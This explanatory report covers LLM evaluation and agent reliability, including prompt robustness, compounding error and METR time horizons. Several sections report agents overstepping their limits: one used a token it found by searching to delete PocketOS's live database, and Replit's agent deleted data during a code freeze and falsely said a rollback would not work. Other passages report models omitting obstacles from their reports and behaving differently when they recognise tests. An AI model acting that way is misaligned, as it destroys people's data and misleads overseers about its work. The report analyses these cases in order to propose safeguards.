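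Paraphrases may have had little effect partly because GPT-4o wrote them and may have tidied up the questions. Letting Claude reason in writing before answering made it more accurate but barely more robust, as its average loss under three kinds of damage to words fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4. GPT-5 used the minimum amount of reasoning and might have done better with more.

Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording and how much from some questions being harder than others. If a model answers a question correctly under a fraction p of the wordings, the variance within that question is p(1−p), which is zero if the model is always right or always wrong. Suppose a model always answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, always gets 20 wrong, and gets each of the other 20 right under half the wordings. Its accuracy is 70%, so the total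 variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The part due to wording is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 24% of the total.

The share was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Each wording was tested only once, so these shares include some chance variation between runs.

#### Split requests in 2026

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested split requests again in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, using 414 tasks from the 2025 study. Across eight models, average accuracy fell from 92% when the request came in one message to 55% when it was split across several. The table compares four of the newer models with Gemini 2.5 Pro's results in the 2025 study.

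| Model | Programming | School mathematics | Tool calls | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025 study) | 97 → 68 | 90 → 64 | 98 → 36 | 97 → 44 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96 → 93 | 95 → 77 | 87 → 41 | 94 → 43 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99 → 99 | 97 → 73 | 98 → 38 | 99 → 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 95 | 98 → 56 | 94 → 38 | 93 → 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 → 88 | 95 → 65 | 95 → 51 | 94 → 42 |

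The loss has nearly disappeared in programming, perhaps because developers have trained recent models heavily on coding conversations, but it is still large in the other three areas. The two studies aren't perfectly comparable, because in 2025 a conversation counted as a success if any attempt was right, whereas in 2026 only the final reply counted. The newer test also doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2. Five of its eight models scored 42% or 43% on split database queries despite very different abilities, which suggests that something in the test itself may be limiting the scores.

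Even in programming, some models' success is fragile. When the user asked two clarifying questions that didn't change the task, Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 99% to 68% and Claude Sonnet 5 from 88% to 58%. GPT-5.6 Luna lost only one percentage point.

Users also suggest changes and then drop them. For example, a customer who is buying four bags for $300 considers buying two and decides against it. The right answer is still $300, but a model may answer $150. Such rejected proposals lowered accuracy on split requests by another 8 points on average. Even when the whole request was in one message, they lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on school mathematics from 95% to 84% and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 97% to 95%. As in the kiwi problem, the model uses a number that it should ignore. Some current models still make that mistake, though far less often than the models of 2024.

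Scores fall less when the user starts with a complete request and then asks follow-up questions. *ToolTurns* (2026) tested conversations of this kind in which the opening request required tools. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 75% on opening requests and 69% on the second follow-up. Part of this drop may come from the grading, because the model that judged the answers could not see the results of earlier tool calls.

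### Remedies for users and evaluators

The simplest remedy for a user is to put the whole request into one message. If a conversation has already gone wrong, Laban and Hayashi recommend asking the model to summarize everything the user has said and pasting the summary into a new conversation. The old conversation still contains the model's failed attempts. The user should check the summary before pasting it, since it may include one of the model's own assumptions or an idea the user rejected.

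Precise wording may help too. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analysed 132,000 prompt variations and found that the more stable ones tended to use the field's technical terms and state plainly what the model should do. "List the drug interactions between warfarin and ibuprofen" fits that description better than "are these two ok together?" The study also found that prompts with higher average scores varied less. This is partly expected, because a prompt that nearly always succeeds has little room to vary. The pattern therefore doesn't prove that better terms make prompts more stable.

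A user with an important question can word it two or three ways and ask each version in a separate conversation. If the answers differ, the user knows to check them elsewhere, but answers that agree may still be wrong. Correcting typos is also worthwhile, but a medical service can't expect its patients to do this, so it has to test its system on the kind of messages they really write.

Developers can also train models to handle split requests. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used two copies of the same model as teacher and student. The teacher received the complete request, while the student received it over several messages and learned to match the teacher's answers. On split requests, small open models trained this way reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. The method doesn't need a stronger model as the teacher, but the results don't show how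 well it would work on the largest models.

A wording may also favour one model over another. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews a study of 20 models on 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. The remedy is to test several wordings and report the spread. This need not be expensive, since Sclar and colleagues searched 320 layouts with GPT-3.5 for less than $10 per task on average. Half of their search looked for the best layout and half for the worst, and it dropped unpromising candidates early.

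*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports a test of whether rewording a question changes a model's answer. The researchers asked models what they would deal with first, for instance when rain starts to fall on an unframed watercolour and on a dog in a waterproof coat. They paraphrased the questions and discarded any version that either of two judges thought had changed the meaning. They then ran each of the 262 accepted paraphrases four times on four models and calculated confidence intervals for the change in the models' choices. They found no reliable shift, but noted that other rewordings might still have an effect.

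A useful report would also give the share of questions on which the result changed, because the average can hide these changes. A buyer learns much more from "82% accuracy, between 78% and 85% across ten wordings, with 15% of questions answered correctly only some of the time" than from "82%". The evaluator should run each wording more than once and read some of the answers marked wrong, in case the marking program has rejected a correct one.

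## The PocketOS database deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. The agent was part of Cursor, an AI code editor, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It sent one command to Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data, and about nine seconds later the data and their backups appeared to be gone.

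### What happened, and who says so

PocketOS's founder posted a long account on X the next day. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this order of events:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the software where errors should not affect customers. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a login detail was wrong.
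2. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that lets one program give orders to another. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains.
3. It used the token to send Railway the command `volumeDelete`, with the ID of a volume, which is a unit of storage.
4. The volume held the production data, the live records that the rental firms depended on. Railway's system deleted it at once, without asking for confirmation.

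On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported an outage of more than 30 hours. The figure probably comes from Crane's post, but there "30+ hours" is how long Railway had gone without being able to say whether it could recover the data. By then the rental firms were already working again from the old backup. Nobody seems to have published how long the software was down.

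Reports also differ on how much data PocketOS recovered. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, writes that PocketOS recovered from the three-month-old backup. That was only a temporary fix. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the company later recovered the database and that the customer has "all their data". PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) describes the recovered copy as a more recent backup, so PocketOS may have lost any data added between that backup and the deletion. A summary on the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* page still lists "significant data loss" and doesn't mention the recovery.

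Crane's post quotes the command and a message that the agent wrote afterwards, but includes no log of the steps in between. His word is therefore the main evidence that there was a credential problem, that the agent searched for a token and that nobody had asked for a deletion. The post is also slightly inconsistent, because Crane quotes a reply from Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper ("That 1000% shouldn't be possible"), and later complains that Cooper has not responded publicly. Railway does confirm that it received a valid request to delete a production volume, sent with a token that had full access to the account.

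A Railway spokeswoman told Chandler that a "rogue customer AI" had used an outdated route into the system. She blamed much of the delay in recovery on a support engineer who thought someone was already handling the case. Neither Chandler nor Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports a reply from Cursor, and Live Science was still waiting for one from Anthropic. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which advertises "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop tool calls from damaging production systems. He also cites a Cursor employee's admission in December 2025 of a "critical bug" in a mode meant to restrict agents. In that case, an agent kept running commands after the user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING."

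### How one command reached the live data

The agent later wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. Deleting the volume makes some sense for a test database, because the contents are disposable and starting afresh is a common way to get rid of a wrong password. But the command contained only the volume's ID and did not name an environment, so Railway's system could not detect that the agent had the wrong one.

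Crane stresses that he was paying for the best model on the market, but Chandler notes that Opus 4.6 stopped being Anthropic's flagship in mid-April. A newer model might have made the error less likely. In July, however, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one, and that backups had saved only part of the data.

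The agent's instructions did not prevent the deletion. The agent quoted a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" that the user hasn't requested. Git tracks versions of code, and the deletion was a web request, so the rule didn't literally apply, though its purpose plainly did. Even a perfectly worded rule could only have made the deletion less likely, because text in the model's context can't block a tool call the way a missing permission can.

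The token gave the agent far more power than managing web domains required. Crane says that every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab disagrees and lists narrower ones, for a single workspace, project or environment, but he concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. These tokens limit where a program can act, but he doesn't say that they limit what it can do there. PocketOS presumably managed domains for its live service, so it would have needed a token that worked in production, and even a narrower one might have been able to delete the production volume.

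Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours and let users undo them. The agent used an older route, where deletion was immediate because automated scripts relied on commands taking effect at once. Immediate deletion is reasonable for a script, which a programmer has written and usually tested beforehand, but an agent writes new commands as it works, and in this case no human read the command before it ran.

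Finally, the backups that customers could see were stored with the data. Crane quotes Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab explains that the command made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. He does not say which copy the recovered data came from.

### Which single change would have saved the data

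| Change | Likely effect in this case |
|---|---|
| The agent asks before deleting anything | No deletion, provided the model follows the instruction every time |
| A token that allows only domain changes | No deletion, because Railway rejects the command |
| A request to type the volume's name | Uncertain, because an agent can type the name too |
| A 48-hour delay before deletion | The command goes through, but Crane can undo it |
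| A recent backup stored elsewhere, which PocketOS can restore itself | PocketOS loses only the data since that backup |

The 48-hour delay is the best candidate. Crane had noticed the deletion and contacted Railway within ten minutes, well inside that period. A delay also works whatever caused the command, including a human typing error or a stolen token, and doesn't require anyone to predict what an agent will do. A domain-only token would have prevented the interruption as well, but someone would have had to choose it when setting up the account.

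Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to every deletion, including those of backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* interprets Railway's blog post as accepting some of the blame. The delay doesn't help if the missing data are an archive that nobody opens for a month, or if an agent overwrites correct prices with wrong ones without deleting anything.

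Off-site copies existed in April, and they may be why the data survived. But PocketOS could not restore the data from them itself, and its customers spent days without their recent records while they waited for Railway to do it.

### Replit's deletion during a code freeze

A similar deletion had occurred nine months earlier at Replit, an online programming service with its own agent. Fortune reported in July 2025 that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent and had declared a "code and action freeze", which prohibited changes to the live system. The agent deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies anyway.

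It then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. He recovered the data anyway. The false statement could have done more harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it would have given up on recoverable data. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged it.

The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* page adds that the agent fabricated data "to cover up the error". The page is an AI-generated summary, and it also calls the loss permanent, which Lemkin's recovery contradicts. The agent may well have invented records, but the summary gives no evidence about why. The cause could have been ordinary confabulation after a database query returned nothing. The danger is the same whether or not the agent meant to hide anything, because a user who sees a full table has no reason to suspect that the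 real one is empty.

Replit's freeze and PocketOS's rules were both natural-language instructions, and both agents could reach live data while doing development work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The separation would have helped most, because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

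### Why the agent's confession is weak evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent replied "I violated every principle I was given" and listed the violations, including guessing instead of verifying and acting without being asked. Crane presents this as "the agent on the record, in writing", and PC Gamer concludes that the AI knew it was breaking its guidelines.

The reply doesn't establish that. When Crane asked his question, the model's context probably contained the rules, the command and the fact that the data were gone. The model generated its explanation from that text, which made an apology listing the broken rules very likely, whatever had led the model to issue the command. Live Science makes a similar point and mentions research showing that agents can flatter their users. The Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked" deserves the same caution.

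Direct evidence also shows that a model's explanation can differ from what it did. The Anthropic researchers who traced signals inside Claude 3.5 Haiku asked it how it had added two numbers. It described the carry-the-one method taught in schools, but in the trace, one group of signals computed the approximate total while another computed the last digit.

Some parts of the confession are easy to check, however. The agent wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation, and a log of its tool calls would show whether that is true. The conversation would show whether Crane had ever asked for a deletion. The statement "I guessed" is much harder to confirm. Any reasoning the model wrote before it sent the command would be better evidence than the confession, because the outcome could not have influenced it, though it too might be incomplete.

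An investigator could also restore the context several times and ask a different question each time. If "Why did you break the rules?" produces a confession but "Why was deleting the volume the right step?" produces a confident defence, the model's answers depend mostly on the question.

### Is it a mistake to break a known rule?

The agent's instructions included a rule against destructive commands, so in one sense the agent knew the rule. But Shah and colleagues class a harmful action as a mistake if the system didn't know it would cause harm. A driver can knowingly break the speed limit without expecting to crash. If the agent's signals indicated that the volume was a disposable test copy, then deleting the live data was a mistake, even though the agent also broke a rule.

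The agent's use of the token is harder to excuse. Nobody had given it the token for this task, and the agent found it only by searching. An agent that was rewarded in training for finishing tasks may have learned to work around obstacles when it should stop and report them. This habit would usually go unnoticed because most workarounds succeed. If the agent had learned it, the deletion would be one bad result of that habit, which is closer to misalignment than to a slip.

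A single incident can't show whether the agent deleted the volume because it guessed wrong about the consequences, but an experiment could. Researchers could recreate the situation with fake data and run it several hundred times, clearly labelling the volume as production in half the runs. If the agent deleted the volume only when the label was missing, the wrong guess would be the problem. If it deleted labelled volumes just as often, the wrong guess would be a poor explanation for the deletions.

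Counts of incidents don't reflect this distinction. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience found 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 of AI systems taking "covert, deceptive or unrequested actions", and Chandler cites them as evidence of scheming. The PocketOS deletion would qualify merely because nobody had requested it.

### Overstepping and incomplete reports in newer models

OpenAI has tested what its models do when a task is difficult or impossible, a situation similar to a login that doesn't work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the released product, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did so 0% of the time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* says the newer model was also significantly less likely to cause data loss or take excessive access in simulated work. GPT-6 Astra set off about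 half as many of the more serious warnings in 54,000 simulated programming tasks.

That is a large improvement, and it suggests that training can make models less likely to push past obstacles. But a result of 0% doesn't mean that a model never oversteps. If a model oversteps in 3% of cases, a test with 100 runs will find no cases about one time in twenty. These are also a developer's tests of its own models, and they don't measure how Claude would have done.

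In November, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, substantially reduce these omissions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, highlights the finding that GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests. Models may behave better when they recognise a test, so the rate of omissions could be higher in ordinary use.

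OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses such omissions under the heading "Blocker Deception". Like the "deception rate" for missing images, the name suggests an intent that the result alone doesn't prove. For example, an agent comparing this year's sales with last year's might estimate last year's figures if it can't open the file, then deliver the comparison without mentioning the problem.

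Crane discovered the deletion within minutes because the software stopped working. When a report doesn't mention a missing file, there is no such outage to alert anyone, and the error may go unnoticed until someone redoes the calculation. As with failed uploads, the surrounding software can supply the missing information, here by listing every failed tool call from its log next to the agent's summary.

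### Ordinary engineering defences

Software engineers had ways to limit the damage from wrong commands long before AI agents existed. In March 2026, Chandler reports, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, the developer Alexey Grigorev's company, while trying to remove duplicates that the agent had created by mistake. Grigorev paid for faster support, and Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours. He then relied entirely on the older methods, adding more backups and protection against deletion without changing the agent itself.

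The main defences are these:

- Narrow permissions. The agent gets its own token, which works only in the test environment, and production keys stay off the computer where it runs. Crane accepts this point: "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." Railway offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and Abdelwahab claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". That is too strong, because an agent with access to files can still find an old token and go around the approved tools, as the one at PocketOS did.
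- Reversible actions. Deleted data remain recoverable for a set time. Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) announced a command that restores a database to an earlier moment, such as 30 minutes ago. It puts the restored copy in a separate service and leaves the current database alone, so choosing the wrong moment does no damage.
- Separate backups. At least one recent copy is in a place that the agent's token can't reach. A backup that nobody has tried to restore may turn out to be incomplete, so Grigorev now tests his every day.
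- Confirmation by a person. The request goes to a phone or another channel that the agent can't use, and shows the name of the database, its environment and the services that depend on it. A bare "Delete volume 3d2c42fb?" would have told Crane almost nothing.

Each of these slows the work a little or costs money, and confirmation also takes attention. Someone who has to approve fifty harmless actions a day will soon approve the next one without reading it, so it makes sense to ask for approval only when an action can't be undone. The person also has to keep control of the decision. Grigorev managed his servers with Terraform, a program that can list planned changes before it makes them, which would have given him a chance to spot the deletion. But he let the agent run both the planning and the deletion, and he later wrote that this removed the "last safety layer".

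## How errors build up over long sequences of steps

An agent may need dozens or hundreds of steps to finish a job. Each step can fail or cause a mistake in the next, so the chance of overall success falls as the number of steps grows. This effect, called compounding error, can make a long task almost certain to fail even at an error rate that would be excellent for single questions.

### The compounding formula

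Suppose a task has n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, whatever happened before. The chance of getting the first two right is p × p, and the chance of getting all n right is pⁿ. An agent completes 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time at p = 0.99, and about 90% of the time at p = 0.999.

To find the length at which success falls to half, set pⁿ = 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides. This gives n × ln(p) = ln(0.5), so

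n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests with short questions understate progress. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy looks tiny on such a test, but it cuts the error rate to a tenth, which allows tasks with ten times as many steps.

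The formula rests on three assumptions that are not quite true of real agents: failures are independent, all steps are equally hard, and the agent never recovers from an error.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested the formula on an addition task. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task supplied both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so any failure must have come from carrying out the steps.

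Seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families had to reply with only the total. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would have taken 69 steps to reach that failure rate.

The model's accuracy on single turns fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the fall wasn't just an old mistake carried forward. To find out whether it came from the growing length of the context or from the errors in it, they replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

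Both causes mattered. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, though this drop almost disappeared in very large models such as DeepSeek-V3. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors, and larger models were no less affected. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way tends to continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

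When models reasoned in writing before each answer, earlier errors no longer made later ones more likely. Qwen3 models in their reasoning mode were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the conversation was wrong as when every one was correct. Their reasoning did not refer to the earlier answers, which may be why the errors did not spread. Reinforcement learning may also have made these models less likely to continue a pattern.

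Reasoning also increased how many additions a model could do in a single reply. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 could do no more than six with 80% accuracy. With reasoning, GPT-5 could do 2,176 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could do 120. By the compounding formula, that corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per step for GPT-5 and 99.8% for Gemini, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points let GPT-5 complete a task 18 times as long. These models are from 2025, and newer ones presumably do better.

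Other remedies worked less well. Telling models to check their previous total first had mixed results, because the checking filled up the context and introduced new arithmetic errors. Deleting older turns from the context helped, but an agent can only do that if it won't need them later.

Agents also repeat their mistakes in more realistic tests. Sinha and colleagues read another team's notes on failed attempts at three such tests. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). In one case, the agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant products. These shares are rough because people can often disagree about whether a step in such a task was a mistake.

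### What tools add

In the addition task, every number that the model looked up was correct. An agent that works through tools can also go wrong because of what the tools return:

- The agent reads a wrong result as fact. For example, a search returns last year's price list, and the agent calculates a quote from it.
- It misreads an error message. "Access denied" becomes "the file doesn't exist".
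- It takes a silent failure for success. A tool accepts a request and does nothing, or returns half the data without a warning.

This invented example has all three. A club has 150 members, and 130 of them have paid this year's fee. The secretary asks an agent to remind the other 20.

1. The agent requests this year's payments from the accounting software. The software returns the first 100 and doesn't mention the other 30.
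2. The agent uses a spreadsheet tool to compare the payments with the list of members. The comparison is correct and produces 50 names, but 30 of these people have paid.
3. The agent tells the mail server to send 50 reminders. The server sends them but is slow to confirm, and the agent receives the message "request timed out". It concludes that nothing was sent.
4. The agent repeats the request and receives "50 messages accepted". This means only that the server will try to deliver them. Three of the members who owe money have changed their addresses and get nothing.

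The agent then reports that it has reminded all 50 members who hadn't paid. In fact it has asked 30 people twice for money they had already paid, and three of the 20 who owe money have heard nothing.

Someone who graded each step separately would find nothing wrong with step 2, although its output was mostly wrong. The best time to check was right after step 1. The agent could have compared the 100 payments with the total in the club's bank account, and the shortfall would have revealed the missing 30 payments. After step 3, a check would have been too late, because nobody can recall a sent email the way Railway recovered PocketOS's database.

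Some evidence suggests that agents deal well with tool failures they can see. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton University study, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents on the same tasks with and without artificial faults, such as timeouts and login errors. The faults occurred with a probability of 20%, yet most of the 15 models did nearly as well as without them. If each tool call has a 20% chance of failing, four calls in a row all work only 41% of the time. The agents must therefore have recovered from many of the faults, for instance by trying again.

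An incomplete list of payments is harder to deal with because it looks like a complete one. An agent that retries after every timeout may handle the artificial faults perfectly and still send the club's reminders twice.

### Whether errors must grow exponentially

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the compounding formula to argue against language models in a debate at New York University in March 2023. One of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" ("autoregressive" means writing token by token). If every token has some fixed chance of making the answer wrong, and later tokens can't correct the error, the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with length.

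The usual reply is that agents notice and repair many of their errors. A programming agent runs its code, sees a test fail and fixes the bug. Suppose a step goes wrong with probability e and the agent repairs a share r of these errors before they do any harm. The accuracy per step is then

1 − e(1 − r)

If the error rate is 1% per step and nine in ten errors are repaired, accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. That chance still falls exponentially as the number of steps grows. To keep it constant, the rate of unrepaired errors has to fall in proportion, so a task with ten times as many steps needs a tenth of the rate.

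Repair therefore weakens LeCun's conclusion but doesn't refute the formula. An exponential decline may hardly matter in practice if it only becomes noticeable after 100,000 steps and nobody needs more than 1,000. How much repair helps depends largely on whether something in the task reveals the errors. A programmer can see them when tests fail, but the club's agent had no sign that its list was too short.

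### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025) that error correction can work over a very long task. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 63 for six disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution did well up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

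The researchers combined three methods:

- Splitting. Each call to the model made a single move. The model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. It never saw the rest of the history, so old mistakes could not pile up in its context.
- Voting. The system asked for the same move several times, until one answer was k votes ahead of every other.
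- Discarding. The system threw away any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since the model had often become confused in such replies.

If a single reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with one another, the right answer wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The table shows the result for p = 0.999, which is roughly how accurate the model's shorter replies were.

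| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of a perfect solution with 20 disks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Each vote added to the lead makes a wrong move about 1,000 times less likely, so a lead of 4 would be enough for a billion moves. The number of votes per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With a lead of 3, the system solved the puzzle without a wrong move. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, because larger ones would have cost thousands of dollars more.

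Voting works only if the copies of the model make their mistakes in different places. On a few moves they tended to make the same mistake, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. Discarding suspect replies helped mainly by making such shared mistakes rarer.

This result is a good counterexample to the claim that accumulated errors must make any long task fail, but the task was unusually well suited to the method. The prompt contained a correct strategy, a few numbers described the whole position, and software could immediately check whether two answers matched. The researchers acknowledge that a conventional program can solve the puzzle. In most office work, nobody knows all the steps in advance, and two correct answers may look different. Voting wouldn't have helped the club either, because every copy of the model would have received the same 100 payments.

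Sinha and colleagues also tried voting on their addition task, but it barely helped. The votes were probably too similar because they were all based on the same history, including its errors.

### Half-lives and task lengths

METR, a nonprofit research group, measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. It times skilled professionals on software tasks, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed in half of its attempts. The agent's own working time is usually several times shorter, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

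Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that the compounding formula fitted METR's data well if each minute of human work counted as a step. An agent with a constant chance of failure per minute has a half-life: if it completes day-long tasks half the time, it completes two-day tasks a quarter of the time. Its 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, should then be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, this gives 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15. Ord took the fit as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict.

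#### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

Hamilton (2026) repeated the analysis with a curve that allows the failure rate to change:

success at length t = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the time scale and κ the shape. The failure rate is constant when κ = 1 and falls as the task goes on when κ is below 1. κ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. These results convinced Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably don't have a half-life after all.

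The change makes high reliability look further away. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would have a 99% horizon of 52 seconds at κ = 1 and 3 seconds at κ = 0.6. The type of curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. The data aren't enough to tell which is right. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

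METR's data also can't show that an agent's failure rate falls during a task, as Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. METR compares short tasks with long ones and doesn't observe how far an agent got before it failed. Suppose half the tasks of every length carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half 10%. Average success is then 39% on 30-minute tasks and 27% on 60-minute tasks. If all tasks shared a single constant rate, success on the 60-minute tasks would be 0.39 × 0.39, or 15%. The failure rate therefore seems to fall with time, although it is constant within each task. A rate that rises within each task can produce the same curve.

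METR's repeated runs confirm that GPT-5's reliability varies greatly between tasks of the same length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, had mixed results on another third, and always failed on the rest, where retrying did not help. If its chance of success had been 50% on every task, all six runs of a task would have had the same result only 3% of the time.

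Zhao also tested the assumption that a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were identical in both versions. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to explain the largest part of the drop. The compounding formula, with p taken from a short test, would therefore overestimate success on a longer task of this kind.

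#### The latest horizons

GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, it was about 4.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were no longer hard enough. The following month, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not find an upper limit, though the model sometimes misunderstood detailed instructions.

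METR's update of 20 November 2026 includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

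A tenfold increase in the time horizon can mean more or less progress depending on where it starts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimated how hard 228 METR tasks were for AI and found little difference between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

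### Has reliability kept pace with capability?

Average success says little about what an agent will do next time. Rabanser and colleagues borrowed four further measures from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, by similar steps and at a similar cost.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user rewords the request.
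- Predictability is whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- Safety, in their narrow sense, is how often the agent breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm results.

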